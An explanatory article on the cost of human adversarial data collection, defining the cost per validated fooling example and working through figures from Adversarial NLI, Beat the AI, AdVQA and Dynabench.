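# The cost of a validated fooling example in human adversarial data collection

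## How people are paid to fool a model

Human adversarial data collection is a way of building machine learning datasets. People called *writers* compose inputs meant to make a particular model, the *target model*, fail. Each input they submit to it is an *attempt*. Other people, called *validators*, check that the mistake really was the model's. The method is also called dynamic adversarial data collection, and most of the literature on it concerns language.

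Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives a simple example in which the target model classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A writer composes a review that calls the tacos "to die for" and complains that "it stinks" not to be able to come back soon. A human reader takes this as praise, but a model that relies on words like "die" and "stinks" may classify it as negative. If it does, the writer has fooled the model.

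Research groups pay for such examples partly because they want harder tests. According to Meta AI, models took about 18 years to reach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Some of that speed came from clues that question writers had left in by accident. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) cites a 2018 demonstration on a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A simple text classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 67%, while guessing would score about a third. Writers trying to fool a model have good reason to avoid clues that the model already exploits.

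The other use is training, since examples that a model gets wrong show where it is weak and ought to teach it more than another batch of easy ones. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) gives both reasons. But in the same volume, Sam Bowman of New York University argues that adversarial test sets make poor fixed benchmarks, because they can misrepresent the task and unfairly penalize models that resemble the current best.

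### The two tasks

Most of the published cost figures come from two tasks. One is *natural language inference*, in which a model takes a passage and a short statement, called the hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. Entailment means that the statement follows from the passage, contradiction means that the passage rules it out, and neutral covers the rest. The labels depend on what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is a looser standard than formal logic. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) described the labels to their writers as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither.

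In *extractive question answering*, the model answers a question by selecting a continuous stretch of words from a passage. The writer types the question and highlights its answer in the passage. Deciding whether the model failed is harder here, since "New York" and "New York City" may both be acceptable. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a word-overlap score called F1, which is twice the number of words the model's and writer's answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. For "New York" against "New York City", that gives 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80%. If the score is above 40%, the model counts as not fooled. Several later projects kept this threshold.

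### One round, from passage to retraining

*Adversarial NLI* used writers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each writer saw a passage and a goal, which was one of the three labels. In the early rounds, the passage was always a few sentences from Wikipedia. If the goal was contradiction, the writer typed a statement that the passage ruled out, worded to try to make the model miss the contradiction. After submitting it, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label and could tell whether the attempt had come close.

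If the model picks contradiction, it has labeled the statement as the writer intended, and the writer tries again with the same passage and goal. If it picks another label, the project has an *apparent fooling example*, meaning that the model's label differs from the writer's. The writer then adds a line on why the model may have gone wrong, and the job is over.

The example then goes to two validators, who judge the statement against the passage. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie. When the validators agree with the writer, the attempt becomes a *validated fooling example*.

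Nie and colleagues put most of the examples they collected into a training set, including attempts that the model had answered correctly. They used only validated fooling examples for the development and test sets, which are held back from training to measure a model's performance. Then they trained a stronger model on the enlarged data and had the writers try to fool that one. Each pass against a fixed model is a *round*, and *Adversarial NLI* has three.

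The first target was BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by present standards. Later rounds used several copies of its stronger successor, RoBERTa. The system picked a copy at random for each turn so that writers could not rely on one model's quirks.

Rounds can be much quicker than this. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds of roughly a day each. They did this by limiting the writers to ten passages and collecting 550 statements per round for each method they compared.

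### Why someone has to check

When the writer and the model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. For example, a passage in the second round of *Adversarial NLI* defines a melee weapon as one for "direct hand-to-hand combat" and contrasts it with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer, who was trying to contradict the passage, wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled it entailment. The writer explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand fighting but not at range.

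That sounds right, and the model does seem to have missed that the passage contrasts the two kinds of weapon. But the passage only explains what melee weapons are for and doesn't explicitly state that they are bad at a distance, so a careful reader could call the statement neutral. One validator did, but the other two chose contradiction, so the item counted as a validated fooling example.

If two validators had chosen neutral, they would have overruled the writer, and Nie and colleagues would have kept the item for training only. If two had chosen entailment, the model would have been right and the mistake would have been the writer's. If there had been three different labels, Nie and colleagues would have discarded the item. A project that skipped validation would count writers' mistakes as model errors, and its most careless writers might look like its most productive.

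In question answering, the automatic comparison also introduces mistakes. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe 100 questions they wrote against a model in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. One question asked what Eric Fellner was working on. The model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The overlap is 8/11, or about 73%, counting every word, so the software scored the model as correct.

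The three writers counted ten cases in which the software scored a real model error as a correct answer, and two apparent successes that came from their own mistakes in highlighting the answer. Validators often see only the apparent successes, so they can catch the highlighting mistakes but not the model errors that the software missed.

Projects also differ widely in how much agreement they require. Wallace and colleagues had at least three people label each statement without seeing the writer's label. If those three disagreed, two more people labeled it, and four of the five had to agree. Wallace and colleagues also merged neutral and contradiction into a single label, which would have removed the disagreement over melee weapons. Bartolo and colleagues were far more lenient and kept a question in their test set if just one of three extra people gave a matching answer.

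*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to questions about photographs. Two validators judged whether the model's answer was correct, and a third person broke ties. The validators also had to say whether the question was valid, meaning that the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A question about the capital of the United States fails because nobody needs a picture to answer it. "Validated" therefore covers quite different standards, and a looser standard will tend to make successes look cheaper.

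### When the writer may stop

Projects also differ over what a writer must do to finish a job. Under a *must-fool rule*, the writer has to fool the model or use up a set number of tries. Bartolo and colleagues applied the rule strictly, requiring writers to keep going until they fooled the model, and only questions that did so went forward. Nie and colleagues let writers stop after five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Sheng and colleagues set the limit at ten questions and let writers skip a picture after three failures.

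Under *open submission*, the project accepts and pays for every question, and adds a bonus for fooling the model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, asked for five questions per passage on these terms. Wallace and colleagues asked for ten statements, partly so that writers had time to learn how the model behaves. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) also used batches of five, and it favours open submission over the strict rule of *Beat the AI* for evaluating a model. A likely attraction is that writers must produce the same number of questions however hard the model is to fool.

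The payment scheme determines who bears the risk that a model is hard to fool. With a flat fee and a must-fool rule, the writer bears it, because the fee is the same whether the job takes two attempts or ten. With open submission, the project pays for failed attempts directly. A must-fool rule probably also tempts tired writers to submit dubious examples, since the job ends as soon as the model's answer differs from the writer's.

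Tying the bonus to validation reduces the temptation to submit invalid examples. Nie and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues and the 2021 question-answering study paid the bonus only for fooling examples that had passed validation. So did *Models in the Loop* (2021), a study of software that helps writers compose their questions. Kaushik and colleagues instead paid it as soon as the model erred, and had other workers check about a fifth of the questions.

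Kaushik and colleagues also had a separate group write questions on the same passages, for the same base pay, but with no model to fool. This *ordinary annotation* is the natural baseline for any claim about extra cost.

### Dynabench

Much of this work ran on Dynabench, an open-source web platform that Facebook's AI research group (now Meta AI) launched in September 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the platform runs the target models, shows writers each prediction almost at once and passes examples on to validators. Volunteers can take part on the website, and research groups can connect paid workers from Mechanical Turk to the same system.

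Dynabench opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Data from *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI*, which predate the platform, became the opening rounds of two of these tasks. The consortium MLCommons has since set up a working group to develop the platform. According to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, the group's goals include support for existing tasks and three new ones a year.

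A figure from Dynabench is hard to interpret without knowing which project produced it, because each task had its own team, instructions and writers. For example, the hate speech team hired and trained analysts, while others used crowd workers. Kiela and colleagues caution that error rates may not be comparable across tasks because the interfaces and target models differ.

### What a budget has to buy

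Adversarial data collection projects pay for jobs or attempts, but they often need validated fooling examples. Nie and colleagues needed 3,200 of these for their development sets and another 3,200 for their test sets, and they could not use failed attempts in either.

Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial data collection will tend to cost more than ordinary annotation on comparable tasks, because some attempts fail and the successes need checking. They also expect the cost to rise over successive rounds as the models improve. The useful figure for planning is therefore the total cost divided by the number of validated fooling examples. A pay rate per job gives little idea of that figure unless the planner also knows how often writers fool the model and what share of those examples validators confirm.

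## Defining the cost per validated fooling example

The cost per validated fooling example includes writing, checking, bonuses and set-up. It depends heavily on two rates. The *fooling rate* is the number of apparent fooling examples divided by the number of attempts. The *survival share* is the number of validated fooling examples divided by the number of apparent ones.

The calculation needs seven quantities:

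- w, the cost of one attempt
- r, the fooling rate
- s, the survival share
- k, the cost of checking one apparent fooling example
- b, the bonus for each validated fooling example
- F, the fixed cost of the project
- N, the number of validated fooling examples

The cost per validated fooling example is then:

w/(r × s) + k/s + b + F/N

### The four terms

The writing cost per validated fooling example is w/(r × s). On average, the project needs 1/s apparent fooling examples for each one that validators confirm, or two if they confirm half. Each apparent fooling example takes an average of 1/r attempts. The project therefore pays for 1/(r × s) attempts per validated fooling example, including failed attempts.

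If every attempt counts as an example, r × s is the *validated model error rate*, which Kiela and colleagues define as validated model errors divided by total examples. A planner who knows only this rate can calculate the writing cost but not the checking cost, which depends only on s.

The checking cost is k/s, because the project pays validators for the examples they reject as well as the ones they confirm. Here k is the average amount paid for all the judgments on one example. Suppose two validators judge each example, a third breaks ties, and each judgment costs $0.12. If the first two disagree half the time, each example needs an average of 2.5 judgments, and k is 2.5 × $0.12, or $0.30.

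The bonus, b, is paid once per validated fooling example. Any other cost that arises only after validation is also counted per validated example, such as the cost of the ten reference answers that Sheng and colleagues collected for each question that passed validation.

The fixed cost, F, includes software, the first target model, and recruiting and training writers. A fixed cost of $1,000 adds $1.00 per validated fooling example if the project collects 1,000 of them, and $0.10 if it collects 10,000. If the project trains a new target model for every round, F grows with the number of rounds. Readers can rarely separate F from published totals. Bartolo and colleagues, for example, give a total of about $27,000 that includes training and qualifying workers, but they don't break it down.

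Some supervision costs are neither fixed nor proportional to the number of attempts. Bartolo and colleagues reviewed a sample of each writer's jobs by hand. For a writer who had completed n jobs, the sample was 5 × log₁₀(n) + 1 jobs, rounded down. At that rate, 1,000 jobs require 16 reviews if one writer does them all, but 600 if a hundred writers do ten each.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical project with no fixed cost, each attempt costs $0.20, writers fool the model on 20% of attempts, and validators confirm half of the apparent fooling examples. Checking each apparent example costs $0.30, and the bonus is $0.50.

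A hundred attempts cost $20 and produce 20 apparent fooling examples. Checking those costs $6. Ten pass, and their bonuses total $5. The total is $31 for ten validated fooling examples, or $3.10 each. In the formula, the $3.10 is $2.00 for writing, $0.60 for checking and $0.50 for the bonus.

Now suppose the model improves and the fooling rate halves to 10%. The writing cost doubles to $4.00, but the other two terms stay the same because the project still checks two apparent fooling examples for each one it keeps. The total rises by about 65%, to $5.10.

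Halving the survival share instead is more expensive, because it also doubles the checking cost. With r back at 20% and s at 25%, the total is $4.00 + $1.20 + $0.50, or $5.70. In practice the two rates may well be linked. Writers struggling against a strong model may submit more dubious examples, which would raise r and lower s.

If validators check every question, including those the model answered correctly, the checking cost becomes k/(r × s). In the invented project, this raises the checking cost from $0.60 to $3.00 and brings the total to $5.50. *Models in the Loop* had three people check every question. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* validated only the apparent fooling examples, because a manual check of 50 questions that the model had answered correctly found that all 50 were valid.

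If the project pays a flat fee for each apparent fooling example, however many attempts it takes, w becomes the fee divided by the average number of attempts. With a $1.00 fee and a 20% fooling rate, the writer needs five attempts on average, so w is $0.20 and the total is again $3.10. If the fooling rate halves, the writer needs ten attempts on average and w falls to $0.10, but the total is still $3.10.

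### Four figures that are easy to confuse with it

Published figures often divide by something other than validated fooling examples, and some leave out part of the work. To compare them, we can assume that each attempt in the invented project takes one minute and that validators spend a minute and a half in total checking each apparent fooling example. Writers stop when they fool the model or after ten attempts. Twenty sessions succeed, using 60 attempts in total, and four fail after ten attempts each.

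| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per collected example | $31 ÷ 100 attempts | $0.31 |
| Cost per apparent fooling example | $31 ÷ 20 | $1.55 |
| **Cost per validated fooling example** | $31 ÷ 10 | **$3.10** |
| Time per attempt | 100 minutes ÷ 100 | 1 minute |
| Time per successful session | 60 minutes ÷ 20 | 3 minutes |
| **Working time per validated fooling example** | 130 minutes ÷ 10 | **13 minutes** |

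The cost per collected example is a tenth of the cost per validated fooling example, and at a validated model error rate of 2% it would be a fiftieth. It is a reasonable figure for a training set that includes failed attempts, but not for a test set that excludes them. Kiela and colleagues put *Adversarial NLI* at about $1.00 per example but don't specify whether failed attempts count as examples. The choice makes a large difference, because fewer than one in ten of the examples collected were validated model errors.

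The cost per apparent fooling example understates the cost per validated one by a factor of s, the share of apparent examples that validators confirm. If validators confirm 90%, the true cost is only about 11% higher, but if they confirm half, it is twice as high. In the invented case, a project that also left out checking and bonuses would calculate a cost of $20 ÷ 20, or $1.00, per example.

Romero Diaz and colleagues use a version of this measure based on working time. They multiply each session's length by the number of people in it, add up the results and divide by the number of successes. This has the advantage of including time spent on failures, but they count successes before outside validation.

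Time per attempt is useful for setting fair pay, but it does not depend on how often writers succeed. If the fooling rate in the invented project fell from 20% to 2%, an attempt could still take a minute, while the working time per validated fooling example would rise from 13 minutes to 103.

Time per successful session leaves out the 40 minutes that writers spent on failed sessions and the time spent on checking, and it counts successes that validators later reject. It is especially misleading for strong models. Sessions are capped at ten attempts, so the figure can never exceed ten minutes, even if almost every session fails.

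The average number of tries per session also cannot exceed the limit on tries, even when it includes failed sessions. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, where the limit was ten, Nie and colleagues report a mean of 6.4 tries, but dividing the total number of examples by the number of validated errors gives about 12.4.

### What to count

If a writer fails three times and then skips the picture, as Sheng and colleagues allowed, those three questions still count as attempts. In the invented project, leaving out the four failed sessions would raise the fooling rate from 20% to 33% and cut the apparent cost from $3.10 to $2.30 for the same work.

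Passages that a writer reads and gives up on before typing anything are harder to account for. Romero Diaz and colleagues skipped passages when they agreed that even one fooling question would be difficult, and they did not record how many they skipped. Timing the whole session includes the time spent on these passages, but counting attempts leaves it out.

On Mechanical Turk, a worker can accept a task and then return it unfinished, without pay, and workers may lose a lot of time this way. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) found that workers returned 26.5% of their tasks on average. The mean time spent on returned tasks was 17.2 hours per worker, although the median was only 0.9 hours. These figures cover all kinds of tasks, and workers could lose more or less time on adversarial writing. The project doesn't pay for this time, but it is still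 part of the working time needed to produce the data.

A writer who finds one weakness in a model can exploit it repeatedly, producing near-identical successes. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that their target model preferred short answers, so they asked for longer ones, such as the "full location" of a television show's plot. Each such question can count as a validated fooling example, but researchers probably learn less from the tenth than from the first.

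The simplest rule is to count every validated example and also report how many are distinct. If five of the ten examples in the invented project use the same trick and the other five each use a different one, there are six distinct weaknesses, at about $5.17 each. Deciding which examples are distinct takes judgment, and researchers should explain how they decided. It also helps to limit repetition during collection. *Models in the Loop* monitored workers for repetitiveness, and the 2021 study of synthetic data capped each writer at 50 questions, mainly to stop a few productive people from dominating the results.

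A small edit to a text can produce a new example rather than a repeat. In the hate speech project on Dynabench, writers made about half of the entries in the later rounds by minimally changing a text so that its correct label flipped. The two versions test opposite judgments, so it makes sense to count both if both fool the model. But the second is presumably quicker to write, so a project that uses many such pairs will look cheaper than one that writes every example from scratch.

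**Some errors vanish on retraining.** Training involves random choices, such as the network's initial settings and the order of the data. A *random seed* fixes these choices, and a model retrained on the same data with another seed may get different questions wrong. Bartolo and colleagues tested this with ten retrained copies of each target model. By design, the original BERT had answered none of its development questions exactly right, but its retrained copies answered an average of 19.7% exactly right. For RoBERTa's copies, the average was 15.7%.

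Sheng and colleagues saw an effect of similar size. Their target model scored 10.33% on the test questions, while a model of the same design with a different seed scored 26.64%. They suggest that writers had partly adapted to the particular copy of the model they were trying to fool. But they also note that they selected the second model using validation questions from the new dataset, which may have raised its score.

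These are still validated fooling examples, because the target model did make the mistakes. But a buyer who wants examples that also fool a retrained model should divide the cost by the share that do. With the BERT figure, the cost rises from $3.10 to $3.10 ÷ 0.803, or about $3.86. The true cost is probably higher, since the 19.7% leaves out answers that were acceptable but not word-for-word matches.

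Rotating several copies during collection doesn't remove the problem, because a writer only has to fool the copy the system picks. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the groups of target models got about 20% of their own test sets right, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so most of the errors were not specific to one copy.

If a writer's success rate in the manual reviews fell below 80%, Bartolo and colleagues revoked the writer's qualification and discarded all of the writer's work, including the good examples. The total cost still includes the money spent on that work, but the count excludes the discarded examples. If two of the ten validated fooling examples in the invented project came from such a writer, the cost per example would rise to $31 ÷ 8, or about $3.88.

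A project can remove this cost from its accounts by not paying for rejected work, but the writer has still spent the time. In *Models in the Loop*, 1,931 workers took part and 1,559 contributed to the final datasets, so the project kept nothing from almost a fifth of them, whatever the reasons.

The software may score a model's wrong answer as correct, as it did for ten of the 100 questions by Romero Diaz and colleagues. Their total time of about 29 hours and 46 minutes comes to 40 minutes for each of the 45 successes they accepted, or 32 minutes if the ten missed errors are included. Under the definition used here, missed errors don't count until someone validates them. A project can therefore lower its cost per validated example by finding and validating these errors, without writing any new questions.

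**Volunteers.** Kiela and colleagues hope that some people will try to break models for the honor of a high place on a leaderboard, and they mention badges as another incentive. If unpaid volunteers did all the writing in the invented project and paid validators did the checking, the cost would fall from $3.10 to $0.60, but the working time would still be 13 minutes. A volunteer project's cost therefore gives little idea of what it would cost to hire people for the same job.

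### Working time or money

Working time is a better unit than pay for comparing how hard two models are to fool, especially when pay doesn't vary with effort. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2.00 per job against all three of their target models, although the mean time per job ranged from about 552 to 722 seconds. Time also makes it easier to compare projects from different years or countries, where wages differ.

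The measure should count the total time everyone spends, not the elapsed time. Romero Diaz and colleagues needed about 26 minutes per success when one person worked alone. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, or about 23 minutes of elapsed time. Pairs look slightly faster in elapsed time, but a project that pays by the hour would spend almost twice as much on each of their successes. With so few sessions, this is weak evidence about teamwork, but it shows how much the choice of time measure can matter.

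Money is the right unit for a budget. It is also a better unit than working hours when pay rates differ, since an hour from a trained analyst may cost several times as much as an hour from a crowd worker. Money can also account for costs such as computing, which have no natural equivalent in working hours. Ideally, a project would publish writers' and validators' hours separately, along with their pay, so that readers could recalculate the cost at other wages.

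### Means, medians and pooled rates

A few very long attempts can pull the mean time per attempt far above the median. If five attempts take 30, 40, 50, 60 and 320 seconds, the median is 50 seconds and the mean is 100. If one attempt in ten becomes a validated fooling example, the writing time per validated example is 1,000 seconds using the mean and 500 using the median. The mean is the right figure for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the total time.

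The median is still useful because recorded time can include breaks, such as when someone opens a task and goes to lunch. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* reports a median time of 28.4 seconds and a mean of 371.5 seconds for tasks that workers returned. Idle time may account for some of that gap. A sensible approach is to remove obvious breaks by a stated rule and then use the mean.

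Mixing median and mean times gives the wrong time per validated fooling example. *Models in the Loop* reports a median of 61.5 seconds per question for writers trying to fool the model, and a validated model error rate of 1.86%. Dividing the time by the error rate gives about 3,310 seconds per validated fooling example, but the published figure is 4,863. For ordinary annotation, the same division gives about 9,080 seconds, against a published 11,537. The published figures would be consistent with mean times of about 90 and 73 seconds per question, though the paper describes the measure as a median.

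Error rates raise a similar problem. The 2021 study of synthetic data reports both a pooled rate, which is all validated errors divided by all questions, and an average of each writer's rate. The average keeps prolific writers from dominating a comparison between models, but costs should be estimated from the pooled rate because the project pays for every question. For the study's most robust model, the pooled rate was 6.7% and the average was 8.8%. A planner who used the average would expect to pay for about 11 questions per validated fooling example, when the project needed about 15.

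## How many attempts succeed and survive checking

*Adversarial NLI* gives the clearest real values for the fooling rate and the survival share, because Nie and colleagues report results before and after validation for every round. BERT, the target model in round 1, had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large inference datasets that crowd workers wrote without trying to fool a model. The RoBERTa models in round 2 also trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and the examples from round 1, and those in round 3 added the examples from round 2.

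In the table below, the number of examples, the survival share and the examples per validated one are calculations from the published figures.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 | 20,320 | 169,265 |
| Fooling rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% | 18.54% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% | 9.52% |
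| Survival share | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Examples per validated fooling example | 5.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Reported tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) | 5.7 (3) |
| Reported seconds, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) | 283 (156) |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the share of attempts that fooled the model fell from about 30% to 17%, and the share of those that survived checking fell from 62% to 49%. Together, these drops more than doubled the number of attempts needed for each validated example.

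The survival share fell because real model errors declined much more than false successes did. Attempts that looked like successes but failed validation (the fooling rate minus the validated model error rate) fell by a quarter, from 11.4% of all attempts in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2, while the validated rate fell by more than half. This makes sense because a writer's tendency to mislabel a statement has little to do with how good the model is. If anything, a better model should disagree with a mistaken writer more often.

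The published agreement figures don't reflect these losses. Nie and colleagues report that validators agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as in SNLI and MultiNLI. If each validator independently agreed 85% of the time, about 94% of apparent fooling examples would pass. Only about half did, so the agreement figures were probably calculated on the development and test sets, which contain only examples that had already passed.

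Part of the drop in the fooling rate may come from a higher limit on attempts rather than from the better model. Nie and colleagues raised the limit from five to ten after round 1, which lowers the rate even against the same model if some jobs are much harder than others. Suppose half of the jobs succeed on the first attempt and the other half never succeed. With a limit of five, an easy job and a hard job together produce one success in six attempts, or 17%. With a limit of ten, they produce one in eleven, or 9%.

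### Why round 3 breaks the trend

Writers fooled the round 3 models slightly more often than the round 2 models, even though the round 3 models had trained on more data. This is probably because the passages changed. The round 3 models had trained on about 62,000 examples from rounds 1 and 2, which used only Wikipedia passages. Round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles and passages from an older inference dataset.

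The Wikipedia part of round 3 supports this explanation, because the validated model error rate there fell again, from 8.07% to 6.92%. Subtracting this part from the round 3 totals gives a fooling rate of about 18.1% and a validated rate of about 9.0% for the other sources. On Wikipedia, the only source common to all three rounds, the number of examples per validated fooling example rose from 5.5 to 12.4 and then to 14.5.

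The passages also affect which tricks writers can use. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist classify the reasoning behind all 3,200 development examples. About 40% of the Wikipedia examples relied on numbers, such as dates and ages, but only 3.5% of the fiction examples did. A model that has learned to handle dates in biographies gains little from that skill on short stories.

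In Nie and colleagues' table, the mean time falls from 355 to 284 seconds in round 3, although they write that both tries and time go up in later rounds. Even on Wikipedia passages, the time fell slightly while the number of tries rose. Dividing time by tries gives about 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 44 in round 3. Shorter passages can't explain this, because the average passage grew from about 54 words to 59, according to the 2022 version of the linguistic study by Williams and colleagues. Writers may have had more practice by then, or given up on careful wording sooner.

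### Tries that do not add up

Over all three rounds, the project collected about 10.5 examples for each validated one, almost twice the reported average of 5.7 tries.

Most of the gap probably comes from when the counting of tries stops. *Adversarial NLI* defines tries in its text as the attempts made until the model errs or the limit is reached, which leaves out validation. However, the table's heading is "per verified ex.", and a chart in the appendix is worded similarly. The numbers fit the definition in the text much better. Dividing all examples by apparent fooling examples gives 3.4, 6.0 and 5.7 for the three rounds, close to the reported 3.4, 6.4 and 6.4.

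The average number of tries and the fooling rate reported for round 3 do not quite fit together. A job ends at the first apparent success, so it can produce at most one. If jobs took an average of 6.4 tries, the fooling rate could be at most 1/6.4, or 15.6%, but Nie and colleagues report 17.47%. The paper does not make clear why, but perhaps some failed attempts are missing from the published examples, or the two figures cover different sets of jobs.

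For a budget, 10.5 attempts per validated example is the safer figure. At about 50 seconds per attempt, the average over all rounds, that is nearly nine minutes of writing. Validators also have to check about two apparent fooling examples for each one that passes, which adds four to six judgments if each example gets two or three.

### Questions about photographs

AdVQA, Sheng and colleagues' dataset of questions about photographs, seems at first to have needed far fewer attempts per validated fooling example. Out of a total of 75,669, writers claimed 33,074 successes (43.71%), and validators confirmed 28,522 (37.69%), or about 86% of those claimed. If the total counts questions, the project needed about 2.7 questions for each validated example.

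But Sheng and colleagues report that writers needed an average of 5.25 tries and about 226 seconds to find a validated fooling example. At that rate, the validated examples alone would have taken about 150,000 tries, roughly twice the stated total. The paper does not define the total, so it is unclear which figure to use.

One explanation is that the total counts only the final question of each job. In that case, 42,595 jobs ended without a claimed success. Writers could skip a picture after three failed questions or finish after ten, so these jobs would have taken roughly three to ten questions each. Adding 5.25 tries for each claimed success gives a total of between 300,000 and 600,000 questions. The validated model error rate per question would then be about 5% to 9%.

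Sheng and colleagues compare their 37.69% with the 9.52% from *Adversarial NLI* and suggest that fooling models is much easier with visual questions. If their total is a count of jobs, this conclusion doesn't follow, because the rate per attempt would be no higher than in *Adversarial NLI*. Even if there were no tries beyond the 5.25 for each validated example, the rate would be 19%, half the published figure. Planning a project around 2.7 questions per success would be unwise until someone establishes what the total measures.

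The difference in the share of claimed errors that survived checking, 86% against 51%, is also hard to interpret. Validators for *Adversarial NLI* had to choose the writer's label out of three, while those in the visual project only had to say yes or no to the model's answer. If we ignore the separate question of whether the picture was needed, validators guessing at random would confirm half of the claimed errors in the visual project but only 26% of those in *Adversarial NLI*. Writers in the visual project also had to study 11 examples and pass a quiz on what makes a question valid, which probably reduced the number of bad submissions.

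### Four tasks on Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues give validated model error rates for the first four tasks on Dynabench. The last column is a calculation.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate | Examples per validated fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% | 3.0 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% | 3.0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% | 2.9 |
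| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% | 2.3 |

The inference figure is inconsistent with the number of examples next to it. The three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* supply 169,265 of the 170,294 examples, and 9.52% of these are validated errors. Even if all the remaining 1,029 examples were validated errors, the overall rate would be only about 10%.

Kiela and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 33.24% may describe only the fourth round, which had just begun, since 342 validated errors out of 1,029 examples would give that rate. This is weak evidence, because about one in ten percentages with two decimal places can be written as a whole number out of 1,029. That explanation would also mean that writers succeeded almost four times as often as in round 3, even though the fourth round used two different model designs to make the target more robust. The round-by-round figures from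 Nie and colleagues are much more useful for planning an inference project.

In the hate speech project, trained analysts wrote the examples and the model had only two labels to choose from. Both facts could have affected the rate. The error rate also fell over the project's four rounds, so the overall rate overstates how easy the final model was to fool. The sentiment team collected some hard sentences from existing text as well as from writers, and the table does not show whether the 19,975 examples include those from existing text. If they do, the rate does not measure only the writers' success.

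### Two ways for a check to fail

Validators can keep a mislabeled example or reject a valid one. Keeping mislabeled examples makes fooling examples look cheaper than they are, because the project counts errors that the model never made. Rejecting valid ones makes each validated example more expensive, because the project pays for good work that it doesn't use.

Williams and colleagues list an example of the first mistake. According to the passage, a judge named Albert Levitt died in June 1968, but the writer's statement puts his death in the summer of 1978. The model correctly chose contradiction, but the label that passed validation was neutral, so the project counted the answer as a model error.

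Another example came close to the second mistake. The passage describes the Indian politician Kota Ramakrishna Karanth as the elder brother of a novelist. The statement says he has a brother "who was a novelist and a politician". The correct label is neutral, because the passage does not mention whether the brother went into politics. The model chose entailment, as did one of the three validators, and a second validator's vote for entailment would have overruled the writer.

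This second kind of mistake is a particular problem for adversarial data, because wording that confuses a model can also confuse a person in a hurry. Checkers will therefore be more likely to reject the hard examples the project most wants.

The validation rule determines how often each mistake happens. The next table shows the chance that each of three hypothetical kinds of example passes under four rules. The assumptions are that validators judge independently and that each has a 90% chance of agreeing with the writer on an easy, sound example, 60% on a hard, sound one and 20% on a mislabeled one.

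| Rule | Easy and sound | Hard but sound | Mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three must match (Bartolo and colleagues) | 99.9% | 94% | 49% |
| Two must agree, with a third to break ties (Nie and colleagues) | 97% | 65% | 10% |
| Three of three, or four of five (Wallace and colleagues) | 93% | 37% | 1% |
| A single validator | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Suppose a project has 100 apparent fooling examples, half of them hard but sound and half mislabeled. The most lenient rule keeps about 71, of which a third are mislabeled. The rule from *Adversarial NLI* keeps about 38, with 14% mislabeled. The strictest rule keeps about 19, with 3% mislabeled, but discards almost two-thirds of the sound examples. For each example it kept, the project would need to collect about 5.2 apparent fooling examples under the strictest rule and 1.4 under the most lenient.

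Bartolo and colleagues used the lenient rule for question answering, where it is safer than one would expect from these numbers because two people who misread a question are unlikely to highlight the same wrong words. Two people can easily make the same mistake when they have only three labels to choose from.

A single expert should do better than the single validator in the table, but experts are slow. Williams and colleagues had a second expert go through 300 development examples, which took about 35 hours, or seven minutes each. Most of that time presumably went on classifying the reasoning, so checking only the label would be quicker. Still, seven minutes is close to the roughly nine minutes of writing per validated example.

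### How many validated labels hold up

In the same linguistic study, the main expert disagreed with the validated label in 3.3% of the development examples from round 1, 2.5% from round 2 and 2.2% from round 3. The expert therefore rejected about 84 of the 3,200 labels and accepted about 97%. The improvement over the rounds is small enough that it could be due to chance. Differences between text sources are even less informative because each source has only about 200 examples. The expert rejected 3.5% of the labels for fiction and 1.0% of those for news, or roughly seven labels against two.

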